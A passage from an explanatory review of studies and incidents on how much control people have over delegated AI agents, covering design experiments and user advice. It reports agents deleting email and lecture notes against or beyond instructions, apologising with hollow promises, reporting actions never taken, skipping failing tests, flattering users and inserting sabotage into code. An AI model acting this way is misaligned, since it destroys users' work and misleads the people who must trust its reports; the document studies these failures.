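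Her alarm was largely justified, since nothing she did from the phone had any effect, but she could still stop the agent once she reached the computer. In her account, she trusted the agent first and then felt she had lost control, rather than feeling both at once. Understandably, she does not mention still feeling in charge of the goal while the messages disappeared.

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported in November 2026 that Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. Baude discovered the deletion when he came back from lunch, according to Cross (2026) in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, so he had no chance to step in.

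Baude was not there to prevent the damage, but he recovered the files because Dropbox, a storage service that did not depend on the agent, had kept earlier versions. The reports do not identify the model or the program that gave it access to his files. Cross points out that the cause could have been a misread instruction, a software fault or permissions that were too broad.

Both agents apologized. Claude blamed its "own carelessness" in its message to Baude, and OpenClaw told Yue that it had violated her instruction and would not do so again. Neither message is good evidence of what went wrong. If compaction removed Yue's instruction, the cause was not carelessness, and a promise would not stop compaction from removing another instruction. But such a promise could easily make a person feel in control again, even though their actual control had not increased.

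### Why incident reports can't show how often agents go too far

Yan chose episodes that people had documented well, and journalists chose Yue's and Baude's because they made good stories. *Babysitting AI Agents* covers a wider range of complaints, drawn from 163,487 posts in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. It examines delegation failures, meaning cases in which an agent departed from how a user expected it to carry out a task. It excludes cases in which the agent simply couldn't solve the problem.

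The researchers read posts to draw up a list of categories, then used a language model to find any they had missed and to label the full collection. It identified 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. The final list has 23 categories in seven groups:

| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Running on without making progress |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction |
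| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reporting an action the agent never took |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Doing work outside the task |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Answering criticism with flattery |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Revealing customers' names |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Skipping failing tests so that the rest pass |

A fairly small share of the complaints were about agents exceeding their authority, and even that group includes some complaints that the agent asked for permission too often. The largest group was about waste. Someone whose agent repeats the same steps overnight without making progress may feel they have lost control of it, even though it did nothing forbidden.

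About 2.7% of the posts described a failure, but this is not a failure rate, because one post might cover months of successful work and most users never post. When the researchers compared the model's labels with their own on 95 posts, the model was usually right about the failures it found but missed about a third of the ones the researchers had identified.

Reddit also gives a poor idea of which failures are common. To test this, the researchers asked 73 experienced users of agents to recall a time when an agent had not met their expectations. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and their examples covered 14 of the 23 categories. Each person then read short scenarios for five categories and said whether they had experienced anything similar. Each of the 23 categories matched at least one person's experience.

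How often people recalled a failure unprompted was unrelated to how many had experienced it (a rank correlation of −0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation). The ranking of failures on Reddit was also unrelated to how many people had experienced them (0.03). Excessive flattery was the clearest example. Thirteen of the 16 people asked about it had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

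The scenarios give a better picture of how common each failure is, but only for failures that people can detect. One of the 14 people asked about agents exposing private information had experienced it, but the other 13 would have given the same answers if an agent had leaked their data without their knowledge. The figure for each category is also rough, because only 14 to 17 people rated each one.

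Participants generally rated the failures they thought hardest to notice as the most serious (a correlation of −0.61). That suggests they worried most about losing control without knowing it, although many of these ratings concerned failures they had only imagined.

Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged. It found serious harmful actions that users had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These records don't depend on anyone complaining, but the rate across ordinary sessions could be far lower. Users also chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, which could help explain the higher rate in that mode.

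### People who carry on delegating

People who had experienced a failure rated it less serious and easier to notice than people who had only imagined one, and they were more willing to delegate again. One participant in *Babysitting AI Agents* threw away an agent's changes and redid the work by hand, but called the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again. The difference may be because living through a failure shows people they can cope with it. It may also be because the study recruited frequent users, and anyone who had a disastrous experience had stopped using agents.

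Participants who had experienced a failure most often responded by changing their instructions to the agent. When reports in Yan's episodes mentioned a change, users tended to rely less on the agent following a rule and more on something they could inspect, such as a hook that checked every edit before the agent made it. This may be because most of Yan's users had suffered more damage. Rewriting an instruction is quick and often helps, but software does not enforce the limits it sets.

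Reports of failures leave out users who feel satisfied, because they have no incident to report. Some may be satisfied because their controls work, and others because nothing has yet tested their controls. The Gemini CLI user with 14 deny rules would have been in the second group, without knowing it, until the agent tried to delete a branch.

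## Tests of designs meant to give users more control

In the late 1990s the computer scientists Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes publicly debated how people should work with computers. Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation, in which people act on things they can see on the screen and can quickly reverse what they do. Maes argued that people had too much information and too many tasks to handle by hand, and that software agents should learn their habits and act for them. She wanted agents to work alongside direct manipulation rather than replace it.

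In most of the designs that researchers have tested with AI agents, the agent does the work and the user gets something to operate directly, such as a plan to edit, a rule to set or a display of what several agents are doing. Any of these could change how much control people feel they have, how much they actually have, both or neither. Few of the studies measured both felt and actual control.

### A better view of several agents

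Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, tested a tool for developers who run several programming agents at once. The tool helps them divide the work, records each agent's session, and has a dashboard that shows which agents have finished, are stuck or need an answer.

The 16 participants worked at the researchers' company. All had run agents in parallel before, but 15 considered themselves beginners or only somewhat experienced at it. Each had 20 minutes to complete six small tasks on one project with ParallelPilot, and another 20 minutes for six tasks on a different project without it. The researchers varied whether participants used ParallelPilot first or second, and on which project. The figures below are participants' own ratings from 1 to 7, except in the first two rows.

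| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed them | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Had a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Found it an effort to track every agent | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting the agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |
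| Felt confident steering | 3.69 | 3.81 |

The first five differences were statistically significant and the last three were not. People said they were much better at noticing when an agent needed them, but the researchers did not time their responses. They also did not independently measure how successfully people redirected agents, so the study provides little evidence of how much control people actually had over what the agents did.

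The tool may have affected participants' sense of control, even though the measured change was not statistically significant. With 16 people and a p-value of 0.414, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −0.6 to +1.3 points. That rules out an improvement as large as the 2.6-point improvement in noticing, but not an improvement of one point. Participants were also supervising about one more agent at the busiest moment, and their sense of control did not detectably fall.

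In interviews, participants suggested why a better overview might not increase control. A person can know that an agent is stuck without knowing how to correct it, and an agent that looks busy may be doing the wrong thing. One participant felt "a tendency to just keep going forward" and was less likely to inspect the work. Two others said that when they switched between agents in their usual way of working, they had to reconstruct what each one was doing, which refreshed their memory. The tool removed that effort and perhaps some of the understanding that came with it. Another participant compared the change to an engineer becoming a manager, with less detailed knowledge to draw on when something goes wrong.

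These explanations are plausible and resemble Bainbridge's account of plant operators who lose touch with the process. But Long and colleagues did not test how well participants understood the code. When asked which setup made the agents' output easier to check, nine of the 16 saw no difference.

### Plans that people can edit

In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) did find an increase in felt control. Programming agents often have a plan mode, in which the agent writes a plan and waits for approval. Of ten plan-mode users the researchers interviewed, six skimmed or hurried through the plans. One said that constant confirmations had taught them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

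Waypoint highlights the agent's assumptions and decisions in the plan. The developer can reject an assumption, comment on a passage, edit the text or add a test that the finished program must pass. In the experiment, 16 developers planned one new feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex.

They rated their control at 4.13 on average with Waypoint and 3.25 without it. They were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan alone. But they spent an average of 18 minutes reviewing and revising the plan with Waypoint and eight without it, so some of the added confidence may have come from the extra time. They did no better with Waypoint on a short quiz about the program and the plan.

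Developers also influenced the plan more with Waypoint. They requested tests or other evidence 20 times with it and six times without it, and they corrected or added to what the program should do 15 times with it and seven times without it. In both modes, the agents put nearly every requested change into the plan. They left out only two, both in the ordinary mode. Waypoint therefore seems to have increased control mainly by getting people to ask for more.

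The evidence that this mattered for the finished programs is weaker. Agents carried out all 32 plans without further help, and every program passed the researchers' tests of the basic requirements, but so did 16 programs that agents wrote without a plan. The tests did not cover the visible interface, so they could have missed some of what participants cared about. Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 runs by programming agents, which often departed from the plans they were told to follow.

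Editing can also make a plan worse. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the full account of the experiment with everyday tasks mentioned earlier. The experiment simulated six tasks, three with sound plans and three with flawed ones. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could correct each action as the agent carried out the plan, some could do both and some neither.

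One flawed plan combined two actions in a single step, and the agent then left out a transaction. Of the people who could edit this plan, 10% to 13% got a correct result, compared with none of those who could not. For one of the sound plans, however, correct results were less common when people could edit it (75% to 82%) than when they could not (89% to 95%). The average quality of all three sound plans fell after editing, though they had started with the highest possible score and so could not have improved.

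Correcting the agent's actions as it worked helped most in a travel task, where the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the instructions. Among people who could not edit the plan, 23% of those who could correct the agent's actions got a correct result, compared with 6% of those who could not.

Being involved did not help people judge which plans to trust. In every group, at least 73% of people trusted each flawed plan. However, the researchers counted trust as mistaken for any plan that fell short of the top score. One of these plans produced a correct result 78% of the time with no human help, so trusting it was reasonable.

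In the study by He and colleagues, participants had more actual control when they could edit, and their edits both fixed mistakes and introduced them. The study did not measure their sense of control. *Cocoa* (2024) tested a system in which a person and an agent share an editable plan and can divide the steps between them. People took part in carrying out the plan significantly more often than they edited the agent's output in a chat-based version. They used the opportunity to steer, but they might have felt either more or less in control.

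### Steering before the AI produces anything

People can also correct an AI's interpretation of a request before it produces a plan or a result. Wang and Pushkarna (2026) tried this in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* with a tool that makes images, stories and videos. Someone who asks for a picture of a party for cats first sees a diagram of what the picture would include. Things the person mentioned have solid borders, and things the AI assumed, such as a patio, have dashed ones. The person can change any of them and answer multiple-choice questions, or click "You Decide" to leave a choice to the AI.

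Eight people from the researchers' own institution used the tool for half an hour and rated its effects from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no change. The averages were 4.1 for the sense of agency, 3.9 for control, 3.2 for ownership and 2.8 for authorship, which here means willingness to claim public credit. All eight said the clarifying questions gave them more agency than their usual AI tools did.

The sense of agency and the sense of ownership did not occur together here, as was also true for some of Wei and colleagues' respondents. One participant had chosen from the AI's options at every step but felt no ownership of the result, and by the end no longer knew "if this was what I wanted in the first place". Offering choices can give people more control over details while making them less sure of their original goal.

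The evidence that the tool increases the sense of agency is weak. The study had no control group, and participants compared the tool with others from memory, soon after a demonstration by its developers. The study also measured only feelings, so it doesn't show whether the tool helped people get the picture they wanted. Agents such as Claude Code also ask clarifying questions in ordinary use, but usage records don't show whether the questions make people feel more in control.

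### Who writes the rules

A household robot can act on its own while following either its owner's instructions or someone else's. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) described four robots to 21 people at an American university and asked how much agency they would feel with each, using six questions answered on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers estimated how much the answers depended on whether the robot acted on its own and whether a third party programmed or operated it.

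| Robot | Acts on its own | Third party | Estimated sense of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user operates it by remote control | No | None | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it by demonstration | Yes | None | 2.5 |
| A professional operates it by remote control | No | The operator | 1.4 |
| Fully autonomous | Yes | The manufacturer | 1.5 |

In the statistical model, acting on its own lowers the score by 0.87 and a third party lowers it by 2.00, but 0.98 comes back when both apply. The estimate for the fully autonomous robot is therefore

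3.37 − 0.87 − 2.00 + 0.98 = 1.48.

Yang and colleagues conclude that third-party involvement reduced the sense of agency more than the robot's autonomy did. This is clearest for remote-controlled robots, where a third party lowered the score by 2.0. For autonomous robots, the manufacturer's involvement lowered it by only about 1.0, slightly more than the 0.9 drop from autonomy alone.

The robot that learned from its user also came with a controller for taking over if it did something wrong, and the fully autonomous one could start tasks that nobody had requested. Either difference could explain some of the gap between their ratings. Nobody in the study used a robot, so the ratings are predictions of how using one would feel and don't measure actual control.

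An AI agent supplied by a company would count as having a third party involved. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports an experiment suggesting that letting people write such an agent's rules is not a good way to give them more control. The experiment had 113 participants in three groups, including the group described earlier that decided on every action. None had a software background, and all supervised an agent through the same simulated day.

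One of the other groups decided only on the actions that an AI model passed to them. The last group first chose a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information.

People who wrote rules stopped about 40% of the actions that went beyond the user's request, compared with 60% for those who decided on everything and 54% for those who had help from the model. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the group that decided on everything remained reliable. The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. (A preference for being asked is not confined to beginners, since *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that 22.4% of surveyed software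 practitioners refuse to give blanket permission.)

The rules made people less well protected, but all three groups reported high control, and their ratings did not differ reliably. However, some people may have wanted the unrequested $12 travel insurance, in which case they would have been exercising control by approving it. Assignment to the groups was also only partly random, because the researcher later recruited extra people for the group that wrote rules.

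### Controls that do nothing

A setting can also make people feel in control without affecting anything. In *The Illusion of Control*, a study of social media feeds by Kristen Vaccaro and others, people were more satisfied with a feed that had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed did not change as they expected, they often blamed themselves.

Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, tested the idea again with 762 American adults, who browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that selected posts by popularity. Others had an identical slider that showed a random selection. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with about one point for a fake slider in the earlier study.

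This experiment also measured whether people felt in control. Using the fake slider raised the estimated chance that a person felt in control from 8% to 12%, though the data are also compatible with no effect. The working slider did no better than the fake one. Having a slider on the screen without using it made no clear difference.

Under Langer's theory, a fake control should create much the same feeling as a real one. Hsu and colleagues found something close to this, but both effects were small, and it is hard to tell within a minute whether a feed has become more popular. People who use an agent for months have more chances to discover that a setting does nothing, but they may still not notice, as with the Gemini CLI user's faulty deny rules.

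### How the agent itself behaves

Developers could also give people more control by changing how the agent behaves, for example by having it ask before taking irreversible steps. The students whose email OpenClaw sent without a preview wanted this. *Assistant or Actor?* includes a sketch of a screen that holds back such a step until the user authorises it, with labels explaining why it needs approval. The researchers have not tested this design.

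There is some general evidence that asking users can help. In the travel task, users who could correct the agent's choice sometimes prevented a bad result. But asking helps only if users recognise what they should refuse, and in the permissions experiment they often did not.

An agent that stays within the scope of the request would protect even people who approve everything without reading it. None of these experiments compared such an agent with one that goes beyond the request. To compare them, researchers could give two groups the same good result, have one group's agent also take a harmless step that nobody requested, and ask both groups how much control they felt.

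Accurate reports should help people correct mistakes afterwards. Waypoint's agents are instructed to attach evidence to each requirement they mark as met, such as the command they ran and its result. But participants never saw this evidence, so the experiment can't show whether it affected their sense of control. Warning people about a problem also doesn't always stop them from accepting it. Long and colleagues cite a study of over 100 developers in which 94% missed sabotage that an agent had put into their code. When an explicit warning appeared on the screen, 56% still accepted the harmful code.

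### Advice for a person delegating work

The experiments were short and mostly small, and none followed people beyond a few sessions. They still support some practical advice. Researchers have tested the following, at least in part:

- **Question the plan before a large job.** Developers felt more in control when they could challenge the agent's assumptions one by one, although the review took twice as long.
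- **Fix a particular fault and otherwise leave the plan alone.** In the experiment by He and colleagues, editing improved one of the flawed plans and made the sound ones worse.
- **Check the steps where the agent has to choose between options.** This raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23% in the travel task, though it did not help reliably in the other five.
- **Use "never" for actions you would always refuse.** In the simulated day, an "ask" rule usually ended in approval. Real software may apply a "never" rule less reliably. In a separate test, an AI classifier let through 14% of the tools that such rules should have stopped.
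- **Say exactly what you want.** In the experiment by Didion and colleagues, choosing the direction of a movement went with a stronger judgement of agency, though the computer was much simpler than an AI agent.

Other advice follows from complaints, interviews or incidents, and is only suggested:

- **Ask to see messages before the agent sends them, and turn off its ability to send or delete if you can.** The students wanted a preview, and Yue's written instruction to wait did not stop OpenClaw from deleting her email.
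- **Look at some of the work itself.** Several ParallelPilot users felt that they understood less when they relied on the overview.
- **Decide what you want before reading the AI's options.** One of the eight people in the study by Wang and Pushkarna lost track of the original idea while choosing among them.
- **Try out a new rule on something harmless.** A list of active rules did not reveal that the Gemini CLI user's rules blocked nothing.
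- **Ask for a report that you can check.** For a mailbox, this could be a list of every message sent, which you can compare with the sent folder. Developers have caught agents claiming that failed fixes had worked.
- **Keep a copy of anything important where the agent can't change it.** Baude recovered his lecture notes because Dropbox had kept earlier versions.
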